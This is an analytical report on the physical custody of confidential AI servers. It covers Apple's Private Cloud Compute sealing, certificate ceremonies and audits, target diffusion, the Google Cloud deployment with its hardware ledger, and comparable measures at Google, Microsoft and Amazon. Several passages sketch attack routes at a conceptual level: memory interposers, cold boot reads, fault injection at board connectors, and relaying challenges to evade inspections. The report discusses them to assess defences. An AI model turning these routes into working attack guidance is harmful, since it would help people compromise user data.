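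Supermicro's shipping records were accurate and the stickers matched them, so an inspector who compared the two would have found nothing wrong, even though the servers were in another country.

Switching the machines on would have exposed the dummies. A stronger test would be to ask each accelerator to sign a challenge with the key inside it, which NVIDIA's recent data-center accelerators can do. The Chinese buyers wanted the accelerators, so the real keys would have been in China with them. Checking only the TPM would be less reliable, because on some server boards it is a small plug-in module that someone could keep and fit to a replica. The inspector would also have to disconnect each server from every network, because otherwise a replica with a small computer inside could forward the challenge to the real machine and return its answer.

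Checking a warehouse for dummy servers need not take long. If half the servers are dummies, the chance that ten chosen at random are all genuine is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If only a tenth are dummies, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 30 is about 4%. The sample has to be unpredictable, as with board inspections.

Other cases suggest that diversion remains a problem. Constantin reports that prosecutors charged a California man in October 2026 with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a separate alleged plan to send chips to China through Thailand.

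Even a thorough inspection would show only that the servers were in the warehouse that day. An owner with advance notice could bring genuine servers in from another site and move them out afterward. To prevent this, inspectors would have to arrive unannounced or check all of the owner's sites at the same time.

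## Apple's Private Cloud Compute on its own servers

Apple runs a confidential AI service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), for requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. It also designs the processor and the server, so it controls most of the steps between the factory and the rack. In its June 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple plans for a threat that Intel and AMD exclude, namely attackers with physical access to a server and enough skill to extract data while it is processing a request.

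Apple has two defenses against such attackers. It checks and seals the hardware, so that altering many servers would be expensive and hard to hide. It also spreads requests across its servers, so that someone who alters only a few cannot choose whose data they get.

On an Intel or AMD server, a protected virtual machine runs beside software that the operator controls. A PCC server, which Apple calls a node, instead runs a single cut-down relative of iOS, and its attestation covers all the code. Apple left out remote shells and general-purpose logging, so its own administrators have no ordinary way to log in and look at data. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, protects the keys that decrypt requests. The chips probably follow Apple's M-series design, which puts memory inside the processor package and leaves no DIMM slot for an interposer.

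A compromised node could see ordinary correspondence. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that it decides in the background when to use PCC, and uses it even to summarize an email.

### From the factory to the data center

Apple's published process has these steps:

1. Inventory. Apple records the components of each node.
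2. Imaging. It takes high-resolution images of those components.
3. Sealing. It closes and seals the server.
4. Activation. It turns on a tamper switch.
5. Revalidation. When the server reaches the data center, staff check it again before it can enter service.
6. Cross-checks. Several Apple teams compare data about the server from independent sources.
7. Observation. An outside observer with no affiliation to Apple monitors the process.
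8. Certification. Apple signs a certificate for keys that derive from a secret unique to the node's Secure Enclave. A user's device sends nothing to a node without a valid certificate.

The seal and the switch are meant to ensure that the server still matches its images after shipping. Apple was already shipping some servers from its factory in Houston by October 2025, according to Cult of Mac's *Leaked photos purportedly show Apple's custom AI servers*.

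Apple's stated aim for the steps after sealing is to confirm that each node arrives in exactly the state in which it left the factory. These steps would not detect an implant that was already inside the server when it was sealed. To catch one, Apple depends on the inventory, the images and its ordinary supervision of the factory. Apple is well placed to do this because it designed the hardware and should have its own design files to compare the images with.

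### The certificate ceremony

The fullest public account of the last step is in a series of SOC 3 reports, which give an auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls without the detailed test results. The accounting firm EY signed the latest one in June 2026, and it includes a description of the system by Apple's management.

Apple issues certificates at a formal session called a ceremony, which may cover thousands of nodes. It requires a quorum, meaning that members of three separate Apple teams must take part. A software toolkit automates most of the work, so that every node gets the same treatment:

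1. The participants confirm that they are using an approved version of the toolkit.
2. The toolkit runs five validation checks on each node, and a node that fails any of them gets no certificate.
3. For the nodes that pass, Apple generates signing requests.
4. An offline certificate authority signs them. It keeps its signing keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign data without releasing the key.

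During this process, the toolkit collects measurements of the running software from each node and compares them with the approved values in Apple's public log. It also confirms that the signing modules have issued no certificates outside a ceremony. One way to check this would be to compare signature counts. If a module had signed 12,400 certificates by the end of one ceremony, its count should still be 12,400 at the start of the next.

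Apple requires the provisioning process to maintain a chain of custody for the hardware throughout its life, establish that the node is authentic and untampered Apple silicon, and confirm that its configuration meets Apple's published policies.

The ceremony is easier to audit because an auditor can rerun a single check on a single node, see which web addresses the toolkit queried, and repeat the queries by hand. These queries also suggest that many of the checks compare records, which would make sense for thousands of nodes at a time. If a data center technician noticed a damaged seal but recorded it as intact, the ceremony would catch the false record only if another source, such as a log from the server itself, contradicted it. The value of Apple's cross-checks therefore depends on how independent those sources are, and on whether one person could alter two of them.

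Users need the certificate because the rest of the attestation contains nothing about the server's case. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) reduces the usual test to two conditions, that the attestation verifies and that the software measurement appears in the authorized log. A node with a hole drilled in its lid could meet both. A user's device has no independent evidence of the hardware's condition, so it relies on Apple having inspected the node before signing the certificate.

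If somebody opens a node a year after its ceremony, the node's certificate will still verify unless it has expired or Apple has withdrawn it. Apple includes "ongoing verification" in the scope of the audited system, but most of the detail in the description is about the ceremony.

Two outside reviewers have pointed out how much still depends on Apple. In *PCC*, a review from the week of the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits praises the design but notes that attestation can give users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, gives the extreme example of Apple setting every node's private key to the same trivial value, in which case attestations would still look valid but prove nothing. He doesn't suggest that Apple has done this, only that a user could not easily tell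 if it had.

The three-team quorum protects well against one corrupt employee, or even a corrupt team, but less well against Apple itself, because Apple employs all three teams. The outside observer is the only participant in the published process who does not work for Apple.

### What the auditors tested

Apple publishes a SOC 3 report every quarter, each covering the preceding 12 months. The first covers the year to July 2025, and the fourth covers the year to April 2026. In both, EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective and gave reasonable assurance that Apple met its commitments. The two descriptions of the ceremony are nearly identical, so Apple seems to have settled on its procedure early.

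EY's opinion is decent evidence that Apple does what it describes, but weaker evidence that the procedure would stop a capable attacker. EY tested how well the controls operated, but the reports don't describe anyone trying to get an altered server past them. EY also states that it did not set out to evaluate Apple's wider cybersecurity program.

The largest gap is in the physical security of the buildings. Apple keeps some nodes in its own data centers and others in facilities around the world that also house other companies' equipment. Three colocation companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, provide physical security there. EY did not test their controls. Instead, Apple reviews the companies' own audit reports once a year and assumes that the controls in the table below, among others, are in place. The right-hand column gives the weakness each control would leave even if it worked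 perfectly.

| Control that Apple expects | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| An authorized person approves access to the data center | Someone with approval tampers with a server |
| The company cancels access within 24 hours of deactivating a worker's record | A dismissed worker returns the same day |
| Staff review access rights every quarter | A permission granted by mistake lasts for up to three months |
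| Cameras record the entrances to server areas, and the company keeps the images for 90 days | Someone discovers an intrusion after four months, when the images are gone |
| Electronic locks control the entrances | The lock registers a badge but not what its holder does inside |

These are normal controls for a commercial data center, and Apple may add its own cages, cameras or guards. But the audit provides no independent evidence that the controls worked at any of the three companies. Apple also does not disclose in the reports how many of its nodes are in those companies' buildings.

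Both reports also list inherent limitations, including flaws that manufacturers build into components, failures at a business partner, and "persistent attackers with the resources to use advanced technical means". This is standard wording, not a specific warning about Apple, but it describes the attacker in Apple's own threat model fairly well. A reader who relies on the audit for assurance against such an attacker would assume more than the auditor claims.

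EY addresses the reports to Apple, members of Apple's program for security researchers, and users of Apple's services for businesses. Anyone else may read a report only after agreeing not to rely on it, so regulators who wanted to use the findings would need their own arrangement.

### What Apple leaves out

Several facts that would help an outsider judge the process are missing from the announcement and the audit reports:

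- How often the imaging misses an added part, and how often it raises a false alarm.
- What happens when the tamper switch trips on a node in service.
- Whether a node repeats the whole process after a repair, including the imaging.
- How many nodes have failed a check, and why.
- Who the outside observer is, and whether the observer can stop a ceremony.
- How many nodes Apple runs, and how many of them can decrypt a given request.

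Imaging's error rates matter most for implants present before sealing, because imaging is the main published check against them. Apple may have good reasons to keep these rates secret, since an attacker could use them to decide what to build. But outsiders cannot tell whether imaging detects closer to 99% or 30% of implants, and those rates would justify very different levels of confidence.

The most important of these omissions is probably what the switch does when the case is opened. If it only writes to a log, an attacker may be able to suppress the record. If it makes the Secure Enclave refuse to use its certified keys, users' devices could treat a working node as some evidence that its case is closed. Apple could briefly explain what the switch does without helping attackers much.

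### Target diffusion

In case its inspections miss a compromised node, Apple uses a method called target diffusion to limit what an attacker can gain from it.

The method works only if Apple's routing equipment cannot identify users. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address. Each request must also carry proof that it comes from an authorized device. An ordinary login would reveal the device's owner, so Apple uses a blind signature, which lets a server sign a token whose contents are hidden from it. Mortensen compares the tokens to arcade coins, which work in the machine without identifying the buyer.

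A toy example with small numbers shows how this works. Suppose the server's public numbers are 33 and 3, and its private number is 7. To sign a number, the server raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after division by 33. A phone wants a signature on the token 5:

1. The phone picks a random number, 2, and raises it to the public power: 2³ = 8. It multiplies the token by this to get 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
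2. The server receives 7 and signs it. 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28.
3. The phone divides by its random number, 28 / 2 = 14. This is exactly what the server would have produced by signing 5 directly.

Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. But the server has handled only 7 and 28, so it cannot connect 5 and 14 with this phone when somebody presents them later. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

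Before the phone sends a request, a load balancer (a machine that distributes work) gives it a small set of nodes that are probably free. The phone encrypts the request so that only those nodes can decrypt it. The load balancer has no information that identifies the user, so it cannot steer a particular person's request to a compromised node. According to Apple, to steer requests by network address, an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer.

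Suppose the fleet has 10,000 nodes and a phone encrypts each request to 100 of them, chosen at random. (Both numbers are invented.) A single compromised node can decrypt 100/10,000, or 1%, of requests. Only one of the 100 nodes needs to process each request, so in normal operation the compromised node receives about one request in 10,000. To reach the full 1%, the attacker also has to copy encrypted requests on their way to other nodes.

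With k compromised nodes, the share of requests that at least one of them can decrypt is approximately 1 − 0.99^k:

| Compromised nodes | Requests they process in normal operation | Requests they could decrypt with copies of all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 32 | 0.32% | 28% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |

Target diffusion works well against an attacker who wants one person's data quickly, but less well against a patient attacker who will accept whatever data they can get. A user who sends 20 requests a day sends 600 in a month. An attacker with one compromised node and no other access would have about a 6% chance of processing at least one of them. If the attacker could also copy all the traffic, they could expect to decrypt about six of the 600.

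The attacker might also identify the sender. Trail of Bits notes that Apple can strip identifying data from the routing information but not from the prompt, and an email in a prompt usually contains names. An attacker looking for one diplomat could search everything the node decrypts for that diplomat's name.

Apple's design also lets auditors check statistically whether the load balancer chooses nodes fairly. In the invented fleet, an auditor who collected 10,000 of the load balancer's lists would expect each node to appear about 100 times. Chance alone would rarely take any node past about 140, so a node that appeared 200 times would stand out. The real test is harder because Apple's load balancer favors nodes that seem idle, so even uncompromised nodes will differ in how often they appear. A compromised node might also attract extra requests by falsely signaling that it is idle.

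Trail of Bits doubts that this audit would work against an attacker who controls both a node and the load balancer, since such an attacker could also fake the statistics. It suggests auditing at the network level instead. Lists collected from users' phones should also be harder to fake than the load balancer's own records, provided the attacker cannot tell the auditors' phones from anybody else's.

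PCC has grown more complicated since 2024. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, reproduces a recent table of contents from Apple's Security Guide for PCC. It lists an agent that coordinates tools across several nodes, and nodes that check other nodes' attestations on behalf of a user's device, so the device no longer checks every node itself. If a task passes through 20 nodes of the invented fleet, the chance that one particular compromised node handles part of it rises from 0.01% to 0.2%. Target diffusion still protects users, but that protection now depends partly on how nodes choose one another.

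### What outside researchers could check

Outsiders can examine PCC's software in some depth. In October 2024, Apple released a research environment that runs the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac, along with source code for some components, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Researchers can't use these to test the physical claims, because a virtual machine has no case, seal or tamper switch.

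Apple also offers rewards for reported flaws and lists "physical or internal access" among the categories. Its published table of amounts covers remote attacks, attacks from a privileged position on the network and accidental disclosure, but not attacks that involve opening a server. Apple says it will consider any serious flaw, but a researcher would still need physical access to a server to test such an attack.

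Dittmar and colleagues tested how the live service handles tokens, which bears directly on target diffusion. Each request carries two of them. A one-time token travels outside the encrypted request and admits it to the service. A longer-lived token, which Apple issues to each device, is inside the encrypted part, where only the node can read it. The team modified the tokens on their own Macs and watched what the service accepted:

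- Apple's documentation stated that the service verifies that the one-time token came from the longer-lived one. The team combined tokens from two different Macs, and requests still worked.
- The service accepted the same one-time token between two and five times.
- The node accepted longer-lived tokens with an invalid signature. Apple's published source code contains a check for this, but it appeared to be switched off.

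They also found that a random value stored with each one-time token links it to the device's longer-lived token. Anyone who has the value and both tokens can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by sending all three only to the node that processes the request, but an attacker with physical access would control that node. The attacker could link two requests from the same device if the node decrypted both, although the tokens would not identify the owner.

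None of these flaws exposes a user's data by itself, and some matter more for preventing free use of the service than for privacy. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks. The findings are a reason for some caution about the hardware claims, because outsiders found several differences where they could compare Apple's description with the running service. They have had no similar chance to compare its account of imaging, seals and switches with a real server.

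Researchers cannot fully check the software either. Apple publishes the programs that run on its nodes, but researchers cannot rebuild them from source code to confirm that the two match.

The Cloud Security Alliance raises the possibility of a cold boot attack, in which someone restarts a machine and reads what remains in its memory. Target diffusion would contain such an attack but not prevent it. Memory inside the processor package makes the attack harder, because the attacker cannot move the memory to another computer. Apple's software also deletes each request after answering it, so the attacker would mostly get whatever the node was processing at that moment. Apple changes the storage keys at every restart, but this protects stored data, not memory.

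### The photographs of August 2026

In August 2026, an X user with a record of leaking Apple hardware posted pictures labeled "Apple M5 Server". *Leaked Images Give First Look at Apple's AI Servers* (Charlton, 2026) reports that the user thought the machine was "most likely" part of PCC. According to tbreak, Apple has not commented. Nobody has confirmed that the pictures show a PCC server. Notebookcheck's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers may be powered by Apple M5* (2026) cautions that they could show an engineering or preproduction build.

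The pictures show a flat, rack-mounted case that holds many small boards. iClarified's *Leaked Images Show Alleged Apple M5 Server for Private Cloud Compute* (2026) counts up to 32 boards, each with its own processor. The boards plug into a shared circuit board, the backplane, and lock in place with colored latches. A service diagram inside the lid lists board positions and part numbers, but Notebookcheck counts only 14 positions on it, so the layout is uncertain.

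Latches and a service diagram suggest that Apple expects technicians to replace boards. If the production servers resemble the photographed machine, replacing a board would mean opening the sealed chassis, which should break the seal and trip the switch. The factory's images would then show a board that is no longer there. Apple could handle this safely by imaging each spare at the factory and revalidating the repaired server, or by sending the whole server back to a secure workshop. Alternatively, the latches may only make factory assembly easier, and Apple may never open a server in the data center.

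If each board is a separate node with its own Secure Enclave, an attacker could not swap in their own board, because it would have no certificate and users' devices would refuse to send it anything. An attacker would have a better chance by removing a genuine board, altering it in a laboratory and putting it back, because its certificate might still be valid. Opening a processor package and probing the memory inside would probably take far longer than fitting a DDRop interposer, so the board would be missing for a long time. Apple could catch this by suspending the certificate of any node that goes offline without explanation until somebody has inspected the node.

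An attacker could also add hardware at the connector between a board and the backplane. A device there would have access to much less than an interposer on a DIMM, because the memory traffic never leaves the processor package. It might still record encrypted network traffic, or disturb the board's power at a chosen moment to try to make the chip skip a security check.

The number of boards also affects target diffusion. Apple's argument is about small numbers of compromised nodes, but an attacker who opens one case might reach all 32. In the invented fleet of 10,000, those nodes could decrypt about 28% of requests if the attacker also had copies of the traffic. The attacker would still have to compromise each processor separately, which would be slow, but would have to get past only one seal and one lid. A separate sensor on each board would help, because a technician with a reason to replace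 one board has no reason to touch the other 31.

The leak would be a custody problem if the machine had ever been in service. One picture shows a chip with its thermal paste wiped off, so the machine was open and in the hands of someone willing to publish photographs of it. The leaker says nobody outside Apple can activate such a server, because setup needs a separate control computer and an Apple account. Even if that is true, it would not protect users from a server that Apple had already activated. To protect them, Apple would have to revoke the certificates of all the server's boards before the server left its custody.

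## What Google, Microsoft and Amazon disclose about server custody

In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to servers in Google's data centers. Because Google holds this hardware, Apple had to decide what evidence it wanted about it. Apple describes keeping a ledger of the hardware and requiring chips from at least two vendors to attest to the most sensitive software. Google has published a fair amount about its own security chips, but much less about how it inspects, seals or ships its servers.

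### Apple's requests on Google's servers

The new servers combine Intel processors running TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. They handle the most demanding requests, such as when a model uses tools or works through a complex problem. Apple's own servers still run alongside them.

This hardware depends more on custody than Apple's own does, because its DIMM slots could take a memory interposer.

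Apple images the components of its own servers, seals the cases and activates a tamper switch. It mentions none of these steps for the Google fleet, and neither does *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the same project. Google may well do something similar, but readers can't tell from the two announcements.

Google's legal obligations also apply to the servers it holds. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a defense and enterprise systems architect, who asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. Apple keeps control of the software, which limits what Google could hand over by ordinary means, but Google's staff still have physical access to the machines.

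### How a hardware ledger works

Apple keeps what it calls a "cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger" of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Append-only means the keeper can add records but can't change or remove old ones without detection. Apple does not specify how its ledger achieves this, but public logs of software and web certificates usually use a tree of hashes.

In a ledger of four servers, A to D, the records might have the hashes 11, 52, 37 and 90 (real hashes are far longer). The keeper hashes 11 and 52 together to get 64, and 37 and 90 to get 28, then hashes 64 and 28 to get 73. The keeper signs and publishes this last number, the root, which depends on every record in the ledger.

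To prove that server C is on the list, the keeper supplies C's record and two hashes, 90 and 64. The verifier hashes the record to get 37, combines it with 90 to get 28, combines that with 64 to get 73, and compares the result with the published root. If anyone had edited C's record, the result would not match. The proof stays short as the ledger grows, needing only 17 supplied hashes for 100,000 servers.

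The keeper also has to prove that each new root extends the last one. Someone who saved the root 73 in June can ask in December for proof that the current ledger begins with the same four records. The keeper could still cheat by maintaining two ledgers and showing a different one to each audience, so verifiers need to compare the roots they have received.

A hardware ledger is useful only if something checks it before a server receives data. Each record would have to include public keys for the server's main chips, and the chips would have to sign a challenge with the matching private keys. A check of this kind would expose several problems:

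- An unlisted machine. A TDX server in somebody's basement would have no record in the ledger, however genuine its attestation.
- A substituted machine or part. If someone swaps a listed GPU for another, the new GPU cannot sign with the old one's key.
- A rewritten history. An operator who lost a server could not quietly delete the record that it had ever belonged to the fleet.
- Unusual repairs. A legitimate replacement needs a new record, so a server whose GPUs changed four times in a month would stand out.

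The ledger would not reveal if someone later altered a listed machine, for example by adding a memory interposer, which other electronic inventory checks also miss. It would also not reveal an implant that was already on the board when the server was listed, because the ledger preserves whatever its keeper first recorded. If an attacker copied a listed processor's signing key, a machine elsewhere could impersonate that processor.

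Apple does not specify which components have their own entries, whether Apple or Google collects the data, whether outsiders can read the ledger, or whether a user's device checks it, all of which affect how useful the ledger is. InfoQ writes that Apple tracks every physical component independently of Google's attestation, a stronger claim than Apple makes. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla do not mention the ledger. If Google supplies the serial numbers and keys and Apple only stores them, the ledger would stop Google from going back on its earlier statements but would not show that they were true.

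### Why two vendors have to vouch for the software

Apple requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for the software attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised. TEE.fail describes forged attestation reports that a verifier relying on Intel alone would have accepted.

Apple doesn't specify which vendor vouches for which component. One plausible arrangement is for Titan to sign a measurement of the firmware and host software while the Intel processor signs a measurement of the confidential virtual machine. The verifier would accept the server only if both signatures were valid and both measurements matched approved software. An attacker with a stolen Intel key would also need to break Titan or get it to sign a false measurement.

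If each vendor's attestation had a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.04% of years. Assuming independence is reasonable for a leak at one vendor's factory, but too optimistic for a technician with an open server, who can work on both chips at the same bench.

The arrangement may still make memory attacks harder in practice. TEE.fail required control of the host's operating system as well as access to the board. Apple includes the firmware and the host software among the parts that outsiders must be able to check, and it allows no privileged access to either. An attacker would therefore have to fit the interposer and run altered host software without the change appearing in a measurement. This is probably the strongest physical protection in the design, although Apple presents it mainly as a defense against software attacks.

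The table shows what the two measures should detect, assuming that every server has to pass both checks before it receives data.

| Situation | Hardware ledger | Two roots of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine server outside the fleet | Found | Missed, if both its security chips are genuine |
| False software report signed with a stolen Intel key | Found only if the key does not belong to a listed server | Found, unless the attacker also defeats the other root |
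| Interposer added to a listed server | Missed | Missed, but altered host software should be found |
| Implant present before the server was listed | Missed | Missed, unless it changes measured software |

Two roots also give no protection against a vendor that builds a leak into its own chip. The Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU both handle readable data, and a chip built to leak could copy it while every signature remained valid. InfoQ concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not break the chain of verification, which is right only about the identity of the software. The Confidential Computing Consortium, summarizing a talk by Apple's security chief Ivan Krstić, describes trust in the hardware supplier as minimized, which is more accurate than calling it removed.

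NVIDIA says its attestation helps establish that a system is running on genuine, untampered GPUs. The attestation covers the GPU and its firmware, but TEE.fail showed that it does not link the GPU to a particular server. A ledger listing the GPU and the processor under the same server could provide part of that link.

Google also lets its ordinary cloud customers have attestation evidence checked by Intel. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announce that Intel's verification service can now check the evidence from Confidential Space, a Google product for sharing data between organizations. Customers no longer have to trust Google to evaluate that evidence. However, the service does not give them an independent root of trust, and it may accept a forged report with a valid Intel signature as readily as Google's would.

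### How much was in place by autumn 2026

Apple said in its June announcement that the Google deployment would move gradually toward the complete set of these protections during a summer preview, but did not list which were active on the first day. InfoQ reports that the companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions are involved or how much capacity Apple has bought.

Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Krstić presented a four-level scale for AI services at a conference later in June. Level 0 relies on company policy, and only Level 3 includes defenses against tampering in the hardware supply chain. According to the Consortium's summary, he argued that most current services reach Level 1 at best. Apple devised the scale and presents PCC as meeting its top level, so it is better read as a statement of Apple's aims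 than as an independent grade.

Apple also promised to cover the Google deployment in an update to its PCC Security Guide later in 2026. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that Apple has since revised the guide, adding 45 sentences to the landing page on July 7 and making another revision on August 14. The August version was still in place at the service's latest capture on October 21. The July list of topics includes a chapter on hardware integrity but none named after Google Cloud or the hardware ledger, though Apple could have put the material inside an existing chapter. There seems to be no public notice that the promised update has appeared or that the full set of protections is in force.

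Apple's audits don't yet cover Google's buildings. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers the 12 months to April 30, 2026, a period that ended before Apple announced the Google deployment. It defines PCC's hardware as Apple silicon, and the three companies it lists as providing physical security do not include Google. A later audit could include Google's buildings, but Apple might equally leave them out, as it does its colocation sites.

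Outside researchers should eventually get more access to the Google servers than they have had to Apple's. Apple plans to publish all the binaries and to give participants in its bounty program access to live nodes in a research mode. Participants could test whether the attestation behaves as described, but they still couldn't look inside a node's case.

### Titan and Google's own servers

Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) gives the fullest account of Google's hardware protections. Titanium is Google's name for a family of security chips, offload processors and custom boards. Titan, the root of trust for each machine, sits between the flash memory that holds the startup firmware and the components that run it, including the main processor and the baseboard management controller (BMC).

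Suppose someone intercepts a server on its way to Google and replaces a flash chip with one that contains altered firmware. The server should fail in this way:

1. The power comes on, and Titan measures the firmware in the new chip.
2. Titan withholds the credentials that it stores for that machine.
3. Titan reports the measurement to Google's control plane, the central software that manages the fleet.
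4. The control plane finds that the measurement does not match an approved value and blocks the machine.

Before Google admits a server, the server's trusted peripherals attest their identity and code. The control plane rejects the server if their attestations don't match the hardware and software Google intended it to have. Google also binds each machine's credentials to that machine's Titan chip, so an intruder who copied them could not use them on another machine.

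Google acknowledges a weakness in Titan when it explains why it also uses Caliptra, an open-source root of trust built into the processor. A separate security chip such as Titan reads firmware over the SPI bus, a fairly slow connection that an attacker with access to the board can tamper with. The chip might then measure one version of the firmware while the processor runs another. An interposer on the board cannot get between the processor and a root of trust in the same silicon.

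Google says it treats the chip package as the security boundary and trusts none of the connectors, circuit boards, traces or cables outside it. This is sensible because guarding every wire is difficult, but ordinary servers keep their memory outside the package. Protecting the data in memory then depends on encryption, and the attacks of 2025 and 2026 succeeded against encrypted memory.

The threat list Google published in September 2024 has the same gap. For memory modules (DIMMs), it describes an insider who freezes a module, removes it from the building and reads it elsewhere. Encryption protects well against that attack. The list does not include an interposer that stays in the server and watches or changes memory traffic. Google does discuss interposers on PCIe, the bus that connects GPUs and network cards, and was adding encryption there. It may have changed its approach to memory since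 the new attacks appeared.

Google's custom boards make some physical attacks harder by leaving out unnecessary ports. Google also mentions signals that report when something enters or leaves a bus connector. If these cover the memory slots, they could be more useful than a lid switch, because they would respond when someone fits an interposer. But Google lists them among measures that its boards help it deploy, and does not specify which connectors have them, whether they work without power or who receives the alarm. Google also runs some customers' workloads on servers designed by other companies. It routes these servers' management traffic through its own processors, but they may lack the protections of a custom board.

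### Guards, metal detectors and insiders

Google describes its building security as six layers, from the boundary fence to the area where staff destroy old drives. Its Titanium document adds that metal detectors can catch someone carrying storage media out. An attacker would carry an interposer in, so the detectors would help only if guards also searched people on entry and recognized the device.

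Google relies on more than building security, which it calls an initial layer. It lists among the threats employees and contractors who have a legitimate reason to repair servers. Its encryption of stored data is meant to work even if somebody steals the drive. Google also requires more than one person to approve sensitive administrative actions, but it does not explain whether a similar rule applies to opening a server's case.

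Physical protection probably also varies by site. Google mentions "lower assurance edge data centers", smaller sites close to users, where it encrypts memory even on machines that don't use confidential computing. It does not describe how the physical controls at these sites differ from those at its other data centers.

### Private AI Compute and its outside review

Google runs a service that resembles PCC. In a November 2025 technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud*, Google claims that user data is available only to the user and not to Google. The models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the servers that receive and route requests use AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

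On physical access to the buildings, the brief says only that Google's security "ensures malicious attackers cannot access data centers globally". That is hard to reconcile with the Titanium document, in which Google plans for attackers who are already allowed inside. The brief also says that the servers resist physical extraction of data, citing memory encryption and restrictions on what attached devices can read. Neither measure would stop the known attacks on AMD's memory encryption.

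Hardware custody enters the design through keys that a factory installs and binds to Titan. A server that attests successfully with these keys receives a further secret key from Google, and a user's device will talk only to a server that can use it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security company NCC Group, trace how this works for the first server that a request reaches:

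1. The server sends an attestation to Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network.
2. Borg Prime checks the attestation and issues a signed token.
3. The server presents the token to Keystore, which holds the private key that can decrypt the user's messages.
4. Keystore checks the token and decrypts messages on the server's behalf.

The user's device has the matching public key built in and relies on Google's systems to check the hardware. It would not detect if Borg Prime accepted a forged attestation, or if Google made Borg Prime issue a false token. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

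Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the project, including 15 on the public report. They worked remotely, reviewing the overall architecture, including the TPU platform, and then examining selected software in more detail. The AMD confidential computing platform was out of scope. The review therefore provides good evidence about the design and the software it covered, but almost none about whether a technician could fit an interposer to one of the AMD servers.

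Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs and builds a chip could add a hidden way to copy out the data it processes. Two mathematical alternatives to trusting the hardware are fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, and multi-party computation, which splits the work so that no single provider sees the whole. But running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these techniques can handle today. The reviewers conclude that users have to trust the hardware vendor, which for the TPUs is Google.

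They also conclude that Google as a whole could still expose user data, though a single malicious insider would find it very difficult. They mainly consider an administrator who abuses access to the software that runs virtual machines, so their finding about insiders applies less clearly to someone who physically tampers with a server.

If Google acted against its users, an outside relay like the one Apple uses would be the only remaining protection against singling out one person. NCC Group found that an attacker might be able to identify users from the timing of their traffic through the relay, but rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users makes individual requests difficult to match.

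Private AI Compute has changed since the review. In the original design, servers discarded user data at the end of each session, so someone who compromised a server could not read earlier requests. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduced persistent memory that works across a user's devices. Depending on how Google protects the keys to that memory, a compromised server could now expose months of data instead of one session.

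Google also publishes a ledger for Private AI Compute, but it lists software hashes. The brief describes no equivalent of Apple's hardware ledger. On the public evidence, Apple obtained a record of Google's hardware that Google does not describe for its own users.

### Cerberus, Caliptra and Nitro

Microsoft's counterpart to Titan is Cerberus, a security chip that it announced in 2017 and published through the Open Compute Project. Cerberus sits between a processor and its firmware storage, checks the firmware and can attest to the result. Like Titan, it should therefore detect altered firmware but not a memory interposer. Because it is a separate chip, it also shares Titan's exposure on the SPI bus. That exposure is one reason Microsoft joined Google, AMD and NVIDIA in developing Caliptra.

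Amazon's Nitro system moves networking, storage and management from the main processor to cards that Amazon designs. A security chip on the motherboard controls access to the firmware, and Amazon designed the system so that its staff have no way to log in to the host. A technician who fitted a TEE.fail interposer would still need control of the host's software, which Nitro is meant to prevent. However, Nitro does not protect the wires to the memory, so an attacker who fitted an interposer and also found a flaw in the host software could have the same access as the TEE.fail researchers.

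A chip that verifies firmware is also only as trustworthy as the process that delivered it. In *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (January 2026), Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues at Google and Microsoft argue that cloud providers must verify that incoming hardware is authentic, and that they can't do it alone. The chip maker has to supply a key or a record against which the provider can check each part. The provider's admission check is therefore partly a test of the manufacturer's records, as in the NIST demonstration.

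### Comparing the disclosures

In the table below, "documented" means the company describes what it does, and "asserted" means it names a measure without explaining how it works. "Not disclosed" applies only to the documents discussed above. The comparison doesn't cover Microsoft's and Amazon's data center documents and audit reports, so their cells read "not checked" rather than "not disclosed".

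| Servers | Factory inspection | Chassis sensing | Shipment custody | Admission checks | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's own PCC servers | Documented, without error rates | Asserted (tamper switch) | Asserted (revalidation on arrival) | Documented | Documented, excluding building security at three colocation companies |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Asserted (hardware ledger, two roots of trust) | Not disclosed |
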